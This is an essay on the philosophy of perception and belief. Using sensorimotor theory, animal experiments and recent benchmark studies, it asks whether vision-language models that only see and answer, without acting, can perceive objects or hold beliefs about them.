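Noë says that when we look at a round plate from an angle, we see both that it is round and that it looks elliptical from there. On his theory, seeing it as round depends on an implicit grasp of how its appearance would change as we moved. O'Regan and Noë identify the visual quality of a shape with all the distortions it would undergo if it and we moved relative to each other. They mention a patient, born blind with cataracts, who gained sight after surgery and was surprised by how much a round coin changed shape when it turned.

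*Vision, Action, and Make-Perceive* (2008) is among the works that deny that the plate looks elliptical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015) reports the related objection that a tilted coin looks like a disc with one edge nearer than the other. Shading, surface texture and the slight difference between the two eyes' views help to show the tilt, even to someone who keeps still. A single photograph loses the difference between the eyes but keeps the shading and texture, so a model may have enough information to tell the plate from the platter.

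Prinz (2006) argues in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception* that, even if seeing roundness depends on knowing how an object's outline would change, the visual system could learn this from moving objects, without help from the systems that control movement. A person who sits still while somebody else turns a plate sees the same series of outlines as if they had turned it themselves. This matters for models because, if Prinz is right, a film of a turning plate would teach much the same thing.

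### A camera felt through the skin

One of the main pieces of evidence for the sensorimotor theory is Paul Bach-y-Rita's tactile substitution system, a device for blind people that converts the picture from a television camera into a pattern of vibrations on the skin. One version had 400 vibrators on the user's back, 200 on each side of the spine.

In the earliest trials, the camera stayed still and users generally failed to identify objects in front of it. They succeeded only when they could move the camera themselves, and with practice they located the objects out in space rather than on their skin. O'Regan and Noë count this as empirical confirmation of their main claim. They also retell Bach-y-Rita's anecdote about a well-trained user who was wearing the vibrators on his back when the camera suddenly zoomed in. He threw his head backward and raised his arms in front of him, mistaking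 the zoom for an object coming at his face, even though the vibrations were on his back.

These trials measured whether users could identify objects and where they located them. They don't show whether users needed control of the camera or only the information that control gave them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people who don't know how the camera is moving can't work out the layout of the scene from the vibrations. To test this, a second person could move the camera while telling the user exactly how it was moving. If users still came to perceive objects out in space, control would not be necessary.

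The device is also very coarse, with only 400 vibrators. Even the tiny picture in the Gemma 4 report's example has 18,432 pixels, so a model may get far more from a single still view than these users did. Prinz separately doubts whether the users' experience was visual at all. A smoke alarm can alert us to smoke without making us smell it. That is a fair point against Noë, but a model could perceive a bowl without having experiences like ours.

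Richard Held had already compared active and passive movement in people wearing prisms that shifted the scene to one side. Some swung a visible hand back and forth in time with a metronome, while others let the experimenters move the hand at the same rate. Held reported that people adapted to the prisms only when they moved the hand themselves. Later researchers found that people also adapted when somebody else moved the hand, and even when they kept still, if there was an obvious mismatch between where they saw the hand and where they felt it. People sense the position of a limb more accurately when they move it themselves, so active movement probably helped by making the mismatch easier to notice. These results suggest that movement is a good source of information about the mismatch, but not the only one.

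### The kitten in the gondola

In the most famous experiment on this subject, Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised kittens in darkness except for a couple of hours a day, which the kittens spent in pairs in a lighted chamber. One kitten walked around in a harness, pulling the other in a small hanging gondola. Both received much the same visual stimulation, but only the walking kitten produced it by moving.

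Held and Hein then tested the kittens' visual reactions. The kittens that had walked would not step over an apparent drop, blinked when an object loomed towards them, and put out their paws to meet a surface. The carried kittens did not develop these reactions normally. Noë concludes that they lacked normal depth perception, because an animal must move itself to test and learn how sensation depends on movement.

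Prinz thinks the carried kittens could see perfectly well. After their release, they walked about and responded to objects, though clumsily, and recovered quickly. He thinks they placed their paws badly because they had never practised guiding them by sight, and ignored the drop because they had little experience of walking on edges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that being carried may have disrupted a paw-placing reflex that kittens are born with. Prinz also says nobody had replicated the experiment.

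The carried kittens' failure to blink is harder to explain as a lack of practice with their paws. But a kitten that saw an object approaching might not blink if it hadn't learned that the object was about to hit it. All three tests measured movements, so none can show whether the carried kittens failed to see depth or failed to act on what they saw. A better test would reward a kitten for choosing the nearer of two panels and count any movement towards a panel, however clumsy, as a choice.

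In people, seeing and visually guiding movement can be impaired separately. Noë describes findings that the neuropsychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale used to argue for two largely separate visual systems. People with optic ataxia, which results from damage towards the back of the brain, can say where an object is and how it is oriented but fail to reach for it correctly. Another patient, D.F., had roughly the reverse problem. She opened her finger and thumb to the right width when picking up blocks, but when Milner and Goodale asked her to show a block's width with the same finger and thumb, the width she showed was unrelated to the block's size.

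A vision-language model might therefore have something like the vision that recognises objects but not the vision that guides a hand. The patients are imperfect evidence for this because they had moved about normally before their injuries. They show that recognition can continue without visual guidance of movement, but not that it can develop without such guidance.

### Knowing how things would change

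Noë replies that Milner and Goodale's findings don't affect his theory. He claims that seeing depends on a grasp of how sensation would change with movement, which someone with optic ataxia may still have. He never claimed that the purpose of seeing is to guide movement. He says that paralysed people may also still have this grasp. Prinz thinks paralysed people count against the theory, and adds that infants who could not move because of muscle atrophy understood space normally.

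This reply makes the theory consistent with the patients' cases but weakens it as an objection to vision-language models. If perceiving requires only knowledge of how appearances change with movement, the theory excludes a system that can't move only if the system can't acquire that knowledge.

Noë says the knowledge is practical, more like knowing how to ride a bicycle than like knowing a theorem. He doubts that a completely inert creature could have it. To show why, he imagines a person who is deaf and blind and has no sense of posture or movement, but whose skin still has feeling. If someone pressed a warm spoon against this person's thigh, Noë doubts that the person would feel warmth on the thigh. The person might feel only warmth, and perhaps guess that something outside was causing it.

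A model that receives a photograph doesn't have to move to find out which patches are next to each other, because the encoder's vectors include each patch's position in the picture. But a position in the picture isn't a position relative to a viewer. The model could represent that a bowl is to the left of a chair without representing how far someone would have to walk to reach the bowl, or what they would see when they got there.

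### What a moving camera could teach

O'Regan and Noë compare the brain to a team of engineers exploring the wreck of the Titanic with a remote-controlled submarine. A sea monster has mixed up the cables, so the screens and levers no longer make sense. The engineers can recover by pressing buttons and watching what changes. Video seems to put a model in the position of an engineer who sees the screens but not the buttons.

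Video can reveal a good deal about how the person with the camera moved, and about what usually follows. The view expands when a camera moves forward and contracts when it moves back. *How You Move Tells What You'll Do* (2026) describes a system trained on first-person video that predicts the camera's future path from what it has already observed, then uses that path to predict how an activity will turn out. The system did better than vision-language models on four planning tests, and its advantage held when the researchers estimated the camera's path from colour images alone.

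Two things remain hard to learn this way. One is whether the camera moved or the object did. An animal's brain can use a copy of the command it sent to the eyes, but a model has to judge from the picture, for example from whether the background moved as well. The other is distance. An object of size S at distance Z from a camera with focal length f produces an image of size

s = f · S / Z

A plate 30 centimetres across at 2 metres makes the same size image as a plate 60 centimetres across at 4 metres. If the camera moves 1 metre towards the first and 2 metres towards the second, both images double in size. If everything else in the second scene is also twice as large and twice as far away, the two films will be identical. An animal that can feel how far it has walked can tell the two scenes apart. A vision-language model can't do so from the geometry, but it may be able to use captions that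 give the distance, or the fact that dinner plates are seldom 60 centimetres across.

The carried kitten's visual experience was like watching a film shot by the walking one. Its failure is discouraging for learning to see from video if it could not see depth, but is little evidence either way if it only failed to guide its paws.

Current models don't necessarily learn what their videos contain. *CaMo* (2026) reports that models trained to answer spatial questions got better at answering them without getting correspondingly better at working out how the camera had moved. They may have been using shortcuts. *CaMo* therefore offers a training set that combines spatial questions about videos with written descriptions of the camera's motion. These descriptions partly make up for the lack of action information in video by matching camera movements to changes in the picture.

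### The view from the other side

One could directly test the knowledge in Noë's theory by specifying a movement and requesting the resulting view. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) describes such a test for systems that generate images. The system receives a picture and an instruction such as "move forward by 0.3 m", and must produce the new view. Some items specify three movements in sequence. Others specify a movement and then its reverse, so the last picture should match the first.

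A vision-language model produces only text, so researchers usually ask it what somebody standing elsewhere would see. Psychologists distinguish two levels of this ability: judging which things another person can see, and how those things look to them. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tests both with viewpoints that differ by 0 to 180 degrees. The tilted plate is an example of the second level, which is much closer to the sensorimotor theory.

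In its second-level task, *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models what a monkey on the far side of a card would see on it, which requires rotating the card's contents 180 degrees. Of the models tested, 91.3 percent scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing. In about 76 percent of the errors, the model gave the camera's view. If one of the three wrong answers was the camera's view, guessing would have produced it in only about a third of the errors, so the models were mostly describing the card as it appeared in the image, not guessing. Many also did worse than their scores on the component skills would predict.

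Changing the viewpoint can also make models less accurate when the question isn't about viewpoint. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) asked models to judge how far a task had progressed by comparing what they saw with a visual demonstration. When the two came from different viewpoints, GPT-5's error rose from 14.6 to 20.5, although a second measure of its performance stayed at 89.4. Small and medium-sized models were affected more. GPT-5 seems to only partly grasp what stays the same across viewpoints, though newer models have since replaced it.

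A more recent experiment suggests that some failures come from how researchers word the test. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) showed models a table with three or four numbered blocks and a figure called the director on the far side. A partition hid the largest block from the director, who asked the model to move "the largest block". The right choice was the largest block the director could see.

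Most of the models rarely chose the hidden block when they received only this request. When Guo and colleagues first asked which blocks the director could see, six GPT models chose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often, even though they mostly answered the first question correctly. They seem to have identified what the director could see but taken the request to mean the largest block in their own view. When the prompt spelled out what the director knew and was referring to, fewer than 1 percent of replies reported the director's view correctly but chose the wrong block. GPT-6 Astra, which answered only the version with the extra question, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

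So a system that has never walked round a table can work out what a partition hides from someone on the other side. But this is the first level, and it doesn't show that the model knows how a plate's outline would change. The poor results with the monkey's card date from February 2026, so they don't settle what the newest models can do at the second level.

Noë might not accept even a perfect score at both levels. He requires practical mastery, and a model that works out the monkey's view in several written steps has something like a draughtsman's knowledge of perspective. But if only knowledge used in actual movement counted as practical, the theory would exclude the model by definition, whatever answers it gave. A fairer test would be whether the model anticipates new views of unfamiliar objects quickly and reliably, without working through the geometry.

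If the model can't, and therefore doesn't perceive the bowl, it might still have a belief about the bowl. Noë's inert person, who feels warmth and guesses that something outside is causing it, has a belief about the world without perceiving the source of the warmth. Noë also allows that creatures without sight may be able to think, and Chalmers found little support for the claim that all thinking involves motor action. The model would be like someone who learns from a gauge that a tank is full without looking inside. Davidson's requirement that both partners perceive what they are talking about would be harder to meet, because reading a gauge isn't perceiving the tank.

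## Does belief need action to guide?

Suppose a vision-language model does perceive the bowl on the kitchen floor, and some state inside it represents the bowl as full. That state may still not be a belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Someone who has measured them still sees them as unequal but believes they are equal, and will cut equal strips of tape to cover them. The belief seems to differ from the appearance in its effect on what the person concludes, says and does.

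Many philosophers give most weight to what a person does when they explain belief. Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that people commonly take beliefs to share a role in producing intentional action. Stalnaker (1984), in *Inquiry*, defined belief and desire together. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. For example, a dog owner who believes the bowl is full will leave it alone if she wants the dog fed, but will empty it if she wants to wash it. Each action tends to satisfy her desire if the bowl is in fact full.

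On this view, a belief is whatever combines with desires to produce action that would succeed if the belief were true. A model that only writes replies doesn't act, so it would have no beliefs, however well it sees.

Stich (1979) describes more of belief's role in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* His dog, Fido, believes that his master will open the door if he scratches at it, and that he can reach a bone if the door is open. He infers that scratching will get him the bone. Because he wants the bone, he comes to want to scratch, and this simple desire moves his paw. Before he moves, perception has already helped to produce his beliefs, and those beliefs have produced another. A vision-language model could have states that play this part of the role without motor action, though it seems to lack the desires and the action that Fido has.

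### Barking up the wrong tree

The philosopher Norman Malcolm imagined a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, puts its paws on the oak and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

We can tell from the dog's behaviour which tree it has in mind. That behaviour also exposes the dog to error, because it is waiting under a tree with no cat in it. Because the dog can move, it can check by circling the trunk or following the scent to the maple.

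Suppose a vision-language model is shown a film of the chase that stops just before the swerve and answers that the cat is in the oak. The answer shows what the model takes to be the case, and it is wrong, as the dog was. It is more informative than barking in one respect, because we can ask the model whether it thinks of the tree as that oak or, in Davidson's example, as the oldest tree in sight. Barking and tail-wagging can't show this about the dog. *Donald Davidson*, a set of notes on *Rational Animals*, recounts a related remark by Wittgenstein that a dog can expect his master to beat him, but not to beat him tomorrow.

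Only the checking requires movement. The model needs somebody to send it the rest of the film.

People who say that belief needs action could mean any of these claims:

- Action is evidence of belief. We find out what others believe partly by watching what they do.
- Action fixes the content of belief. What a state represents depends on the actions it leads to.
- Action is part of what belief is. A state that could not guide action would not be a belief, whatever it represented.

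The claim about evidence could be true even if the claims about content and about the nature of belief were false. Similarly, a fever is evidence of an infection, but the infection doesn't consist in having a fever.

### Watching what a model does

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) defend the importance of behavioural evidence and criticise attempts to find a model's beliefs by examining its internals alone. Such attempts commonly use a probe, a small program that learns to predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. They argue that even a successful probe can't show whether the model believes the sentence or merely accepts it.

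To accept something, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as true for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A roofer may believe that a ladder is sound but act as if it isn't, because a fall could kill her. If she were only changing a light bulb, she would trust the ladder, though her belief about it would be the same. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly steady across contexts, while acceptances vary with the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede say that we have to vary both the evidence and the stakes to tell them apart. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would conclude that flight exists.

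The behaviour Friedman and Duede have in mind includes moves in a conversation, generated images and calls to software tools, so it doesn't require limbs. They describe an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked language models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils through a tool call. The models then debated the question or read about it. When Geng and colleagues repeated the test, the models' stated opinions had shifted significantly, and their choices had shifted accordingly. Friedman and Duede add that one can report this result without assuming that the models really believed anything.

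We could run a similar test with the bowl, using only pictures and words. We show the model a photograph and ask whether there is food in the bowl, then replace the food with pebbles and ask again. We also tell it that the dog is ill and that a mistake could be dangerous. If the model's estimate changes with the contents of the bowl but not with the warning, and the warning makes its advice more cautious, it is behaving like a believer.

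A model that only sees and speaks can therefore provide evidence of belief. But the evidence is weaker than it is for people, because we often check what people say against what they do. If someone says the ice is safe but won't step on it, we doubt she believes it. We can only check what this model says against other things it says.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that complete access to a model's internals partly makes up for the limited behavioural evidence. Friedman and Duede doubt that such access is enough on its own, but it could still help check the model's answers. If the model output "food" while a well-tested probe indicated that it was representing pebbles, that would be a reason to distrust the answer.

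### The chicken and the cupboard

The claim that action fixes the content of a belief goes back at least to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1927 about a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar (discussed in *Success semantics*, Nanay 2012). The chicken's avoidance is useful if, and only if, the caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that when a set of actions is useful exactly when something is true, we might call those actions a belief that it is true. On this view, we can say what the chicken believes without finding a sentence in its head.

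J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs. On his account, a belief B has as its truth condition the fact p that would guarantee success whatever its holder wanted:

if p, then the action that B and desire d would cause fulfils d, for every desire d.

One difficulty is that success usually depends on several beliefs. A person who correctly believes that there are cookies in the cupboard won't get any if she is wrong about where the cupboard is. Whyte's defenders reply that the same belief contributes to many actions, each time alongside different beliefs, so we can work out its content much as we solve simultaneous equations.

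Unexpected obstacles are harder to deal with. Her beliefs about the cookies and the cupboard may all be true, yet she may fail because the door is locked. Whyte says she also acts on a belief that nothing will get in her way, and this belief is false. Nanay replies that people often act when they think there is only a chance of success, so they don't need that belief to act. If we instead define the extra belief as whatever would guarantee success when added to her other beliefs, Whyte's claim becomes true by definition and explains nothing.

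Nanay keeps Ramsey's idea only for simple states that immediately precede and guide an action, such as one representing a cup's location while a hand reaches for it. He argues that these states are not beliefs. Ramsey did not mean his account to cover beliefs that people express in words.

This considerably weakens the case against vision-language models. If Nanay is right, the version of the theory most likely to be true applies to states that guide movement, not to beliefs. The chicken has such states and a model that only writes doesn't, but it isn't obvious that this makes the chicken any more capable of belief.

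### From indicator to belief

Fred Dretske gave a different account of how action produces content in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). As Stich (1990) explains in *Building Belief*, Dretske took from Ramsey and David Armstrong the idea that beliefs are "maps by means of which we steer". His account starts with an indicator, a state that occurs only when something else is the case. If C is the indicator and F the condition it indicates, then, given fixed background conditions,

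P(F | C) = 1.

Smoke indicates fire in this sense, but smoke is not a belief. Dretske's main example of an indicator becoming a belief is a rat in a box where pressing a bar produces food only while a light is on. Some state C in the rat's brain indicates that the light is on. At first C has no effect on bar pressing. Because C indicates that the light is on, training then connects it to M, the movement of pressing the bar. C now has the function of indicating that the light is on. Since things can fail to perform their functions, C can now misrepresent, and it counts as a belief or at least a forerunner of one.

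Dretske distinguishes what triggers behaviour from what structures it. A drop in room temperature triggers a thermostat to turn on the heater, but it turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because someone wired it that way. For Dretske, beliefs help explain behaviour in the way the wiring does. In a vision-language model, the photograph triggers the reply, while training connects a certain internal state to the word "dog".

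*Forward-Looking Content* describes Dretske's process as reinforcement learning, in which reward puts indicators in control of behaviour. Developers also use reinforcement learning on vision-language models, rewarding correct answers about pictures. Dretske's examples involve bodily movement, but the definition that Ludwig (1993) quotes in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* requires only that a state has gained "control over output", so a written answer could qualify. Even if bodily movement were required, a person saying "dog" would meet the requirement because the tongue moves, and it would be odd if the same answer didn't count when it appeared on a screen. The important part of Dretske's explanation is that a state gains control because of what it indicates, which can happen without bodily movement.

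Training also rarely produces a perfect indicator, since any model gets some pictures wrong. But the rat's brain has the same problem if C can occur when the light is off. Requiring a probability of one is a difficulty for Dretske's theory in general, so it gives no special reason to exclude models.

Stich doubts that the theory gives C a definite content even in the rat. When the light is on, a switch is closed and pressing the bar will produce food, so C indicates all three, and it is unclear which of them it has the function of indicating. He raises a similar problem about birds that learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul. The harmless viceroy looks like the monarch. If a bird lives among monarchs alone, it learns to avoid monarchs, but where both species are common, its internal state indicates only that a monarch or a viceroy is present. Stich argues that for some mixes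 in between, no principle settles which of these the state indicates. The bird acts on butterflies about as directly as an animal can, by eating them, but the uncertainty remains. So motor action does not reliably give states the precise content that critics find missing in models.

Ludwig objects more broadly that a belief isn't tied to one kind of movement. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may insult you back, hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. Yet in Dretske's account, a state C gets its content from causing one kind of movement, M, so its content can't explain why C later causes a different kind. Ludwig also argues that the content can't explain why C causes M, because C acquires the function that gives it content only once it has come to cause M.

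Ludwig's point about insults seems right, and it also implies that a belief depends less on any particular kind of output. A belief needs a flexible role. In a capable model, the state that represents the bowl as full could affect a caption, a yes-or-no answer, a translation of that answer into French and an estimate of when the dog will next need feeding. Whether that role is enough for belief depends on whether action is part of what belief is.

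### Asserting, inferring and betting

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a belief as a cluster of dispositions we associate with it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to say so, and to conclude that there is something in the fridge and that there is beer in the house. Going to the fridge when thirsty is only one of many dispositions in the cluster, and a vision-language model may have many of the others.

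The part about drawing conclusions has some experimental support from cases described in text. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before, so what a model had worked out made a real difference to what it later said.

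Smolin and Wilder also tested something much closer to Stalnaker's definition. Suppose a bet pays r points if a patient has kidney disease and costs one point if not. If the probability of disease is p, the expected gain is

r · p − (1 − p),

which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). With r = 4, a player who wants points should bet whenever the probability is above 20 percent. With r = 19, the threshold is 5 percent. Smolin and Wilder varied the payoffs and also presented the same choices in two other forms, as a stated probability threshold and as costs for different mistakes. The choices of weaker models depended on the form, and these models often needed a higher probability before they would place a bet. In the strongest model, these effects largely disappeared, and its choices came closest to following the thresholds it had been given.

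When the goal changed, the choice changed to suit it while the inferred degree of belief stayed the same, which is how a belief should work under the functional-role argument. The choice was only a written answer, so words can apparently fill much of the role that Stalnaker gives to action. The experiment is limited because the goals came from the prompt and the models had no use for the points.

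Researchers sometimes make the action requirement very easy to meet. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) divides a model's response into a reasoning phase and a final decision, and counts the decision as the action. This is reasonable for an experiment on whether internal states guide answers, but it can't settle a dispute with someone who thinks belief requires more than answering.

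### A librarian's words

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give interpretationists a reason to accept verbal behaviour. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, they consider the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people wrote and have no beliefs. They defend this view against the objection that models write new sentences. A new sentence can get its meaning from human text if the model takes its words from that text and reliably combines them in intelligible ways.

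Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a historical figure of its choice and state facts about that person. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though probably nobody had used it for him before. A simple explanation is that the model intended it to. An interpretationist can count such cases as evidence that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, because that intention explains its behaviour well.

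The reference might still come from people, such as the user who requested the name. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would refer to Robespierre even if a random process had produced the prompt. They consider this response and several others only briefly, and they assume, without testing it systematically, that models can use new names reliably. The example is therefore more convincing as a challenge to the library view than as proof of belief.

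A vision-language model allows a better version of the test. We could ask it to name a chipped bowl in a new photograph, then show it pictures of the same kitchen from other angles and use that name to ask where the bowl is. The model could not have learned the link between that name and that bowl from human text. If it kept using the name correctly, the easiest explanation would be that it took the name to stand for the bowl and recognised the bowl again. But the interpretationist attributes beliefs, desires and intentions together. On this view, the model's speech would count as action, so the model would not be a believer that never acts.

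Goldstein and Levinstein think a vision-language model's images help answer doubts about whether models represent the world. They treat the question of whether models have sufficiently stable dispositions to act as a separate challenge, and adding visual input doesn't meet it.

### Going to see whether the pot is full

Shanahan's "primal scene" for the word "belief" is going to see whether a pot is full, which combines moving, looking, finding something out and adjusting what one says and does. His scale of AI systems starts with the bare language model, which only gives a probability for each possible next token. It does nothing until someone builds a larger system around it, and Shanahan thinks it is misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs. A simple chatbot does behave in some way, and it is natural to say loosely that it "thinks" you wrote a certain paper. The next steps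 add image input, then a wider range of actions, such as fetching web pages or running programs, and then control of a robot or a figure in a virtual world.

In Shanahan's account, a vision-language model that only answers questions is one step above the chatbot. His subject is how people should use the word "belief", so he isn't ruling that such a model has none. When he says that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means roughly that the word isn't always appropriate for them where it would be for a person who said the same thing. The word becomes more appropriate by degrees, and he names no step at which belief begins. In 2022 he doubted that pictures could connect a frozen model to the world in the right way, but he presents his later account as a clarification of the same position.

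His scale also doesn't require physical movement. A figure in a virtual world can cross a room and look into a virtual pot without moving any physical matter. A system's place on the scale seems to depend on whether it can find things out by its own activity and adjust to the result.

Where people first used a word may be a poor guide to where it applies now. A bedridden patient may ask a nurse whether the pot is full, believe the answer and ask for tea. We don't need to qualify the word "believe" for her. Shanahan could reply that the patient shares the rest of human life with us and the model doesn't. That is fair, but it means her inability to walk to the pot matters much less than the primal scene first suggests.

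### Nothing to lose

A critic can accept all this and still say that the model's words aren't guided by belief, because nothing is at stake for the model. The chicken gets sick if it is wrong about a caterpillar, but only the user suffers if the model calls a poisonous one harmless.

People believe many things that make no practical difference to them, such as that garden snails are hermaphrodites. A defender of the functional role can say that this belief could still guide action, since it would affect its holder's answer in a quiz they wanted to win. The model's states can also combine with goals, but in the betting experiment those goals came from outside the model.

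It is unclear whether a vision-language model's trained tendency to answer well counts as a desire. *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), a blog post about Stalnaker's definition of desire, reports an objection from the philosopher Graham Oddie. In Oddie's example, a demon puts a chip in a man's brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach whenever he believes he can. By Stalnaker's definition the man desires that the radios be on, but he may see nothing good about it. A model trained to answer questions could likewise meet the definition without seeing anything good about answering well.

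The example is less damaging for belief. The man's belief that he can turn on a particular radio guides his hand, even if his urge to turn it on isn't a real desire. So a state can apparently guide behaviour as a belief does without serving a goal its holder cares about. This doesn't show that something could have beliefs without any desires, since the man presumably has ordinary desires about everything else. Davidson would deny that this is possible, because he thought that beliefs and desires come only in large groups.

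Stakes also matter less to belief than to acceptance. The roofer's plans change with the height of the ladder, but her belief about whether it is sound shouldn't, so high stakes are useful for testing whether she has the belief but don't have to be part of it.

On the strict view, a state is a belief only if it can guide motor action. A completely paralyzed person can believe that the nurse has left the room, so the view must concern what she would do if she could move. The same applies to models. Some have learned to use tools or control robots, and the state that now makes such a model write "the bowl is empty" might make it order dog food or fill the bowl if someone reconnected it to those tools or robots. Of these, only filling the bowl is clearly a motor action. A model that has only learned to answer questions would need further training before its states could guide such actions. On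 the strict view it therefore has no beliefs, even though it can provide evidence of belief and may have states with content.

Whether the failure matters depends on the theory of belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast two theories that define belief by its role. Narrow dispositionalists look only at dispositions to behave and to reason, so they can count a model's answers and inferences toward its having beliefs. Psychofunctionalists define that role using the best scientific theory of human psychology, so they may deny beliefs to any system whose internal organisation differs greatly from ours, even if it is given an arm.

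## What can be learned about the world by watching alone?

Anyone who believes that a bowl is full of dog food would also expect the food to stay there when a chair hides it, and to spill if someone tips the bowl. A dog could have learned this by pushing bowls around, but a vision-language model has to learn it from text, pictures and films that people made. If watching couldn't teach such things, the model might still have a belief about the bowl, but with very few of the expectations that usually accompany it.

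### Rating 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of words with ratings by language models. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 raters, and covered 18 scales. Seven scales measure properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how easy its meaning is to imagine. Six measure how much people experience what the word refers to through a given sense, and five measure how much they experience it through action with a given body part, such as the hand or foot.

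Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, these questions about some 4,442 words. When they asked how much the model experienced a word through its senses, the response was that it had no body, so they instead asked how much human beings experience the word that way.

They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agree with each other. The models met this standard in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales unrelated to the senses or movement, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement. The models therefore did worst on movement. But on another measure, which compares how the words are arranged relative to one another, the two Google models did about equally badly on the senses and on movement.

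Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap in movement. People may seldom write about the movements involved in using an object, or concepts of movement may depend more heavily on having a body. Videos of people using objects could help a model if the movements are seldom described in text, but probably not if the concepts depend on having a body.

Training on images seemed to help. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), compares GPT-3.5, which had learned from text alone, with GPT-4, which had also learned from images. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 on the visual scale, from 0.26 to 0.91 on ease of imagining, and from 0.38 to 0.58 for actions with the foot or leg. In the 2025 version, the gains were generally larger on scales more closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision accounted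 for about 70 percent of the variation in the gains from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26 percent from PaLM to Gemini.

But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than image input. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model without image input, performed comparably to GPT-4. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which they believed to be similar in size. GPT-4o takes in sound and video as well as images. Over 3,611 words, GPT-4's visual ratings correlated with people's at 0.69, about the same as the correlation between two groups of people, while GPT-4o's correlated at only 0.44. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 on sensations from inside the body. This comparison makes it harder to credit images with GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but it doesn't show that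 images made no difference, since both models take them in.

These ratings are also an indirect measure of concepts. A model could learn from text how strongly people associate "kick" with their legs without having much of a concept of kicking.

### Pictures and text, learned separately

Researchers can also study what watching can teach by comparing a model trained only on pictures with one trained only on text. If both arrange things similarly, it is probably because both have learned something about the world.

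Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, made this comparison with 14 vision models and 14 language models. For each concept, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many pictures of the thing, and a language model's vectors for the word in many Wikipedia sentences. They then looked for the rotation R that best carried the picture vectors, A, onto the word vectors, B:

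minimise ‖RA − B‖, where RᵀR = I.

The condition on the right rules out stretching or bending. A rotation can turn the whole arrangement of pictures but can't move dogs closer to wolves. It therefore fits well only if the two arrangements already have nearly the same shape. Li and colleagues fitted the rotation on 70 percent of the concepts and tested it on the rest, with 79,059 words as possible answers. In the best cases, a correct word was among the 100 nearest for about 64 percent of the concepts. When they shuffled the words, this fell to about 0.1 percent. Larger language models generally did better.

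A hundred words is a generous target, though. The words nearest to pictures of a royal palm included "oil palm" and "coconut palm", but also "palaces" and "palatinate", which resemble "palm" only in spelling. The vision models that scored best had also learned from pictures that people had sorted into named kinds of object, so their training included some human categories. Models that had learned by filling in missing parts of unlabeled pictures scored lowest of the three families.

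The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. The evidence since then has been mixed. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the trend did not continue in newer language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that it did continue if the test captions were clean and informative.

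Herbst and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture i they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model, Vᵢ, and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, Tᵢ. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

m = (1/1024) Σᵢ |Vᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / 10

Unrelated lists would score about 0.01. With good captions, the best pairs of models scored above 0.3, meaning that about three of the ten neighbours were the same. This was higher than CLIP's score, whose two networks were trained to match pictures with text. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, scored about 0.5. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, one pair of newer models reached only 0.143.

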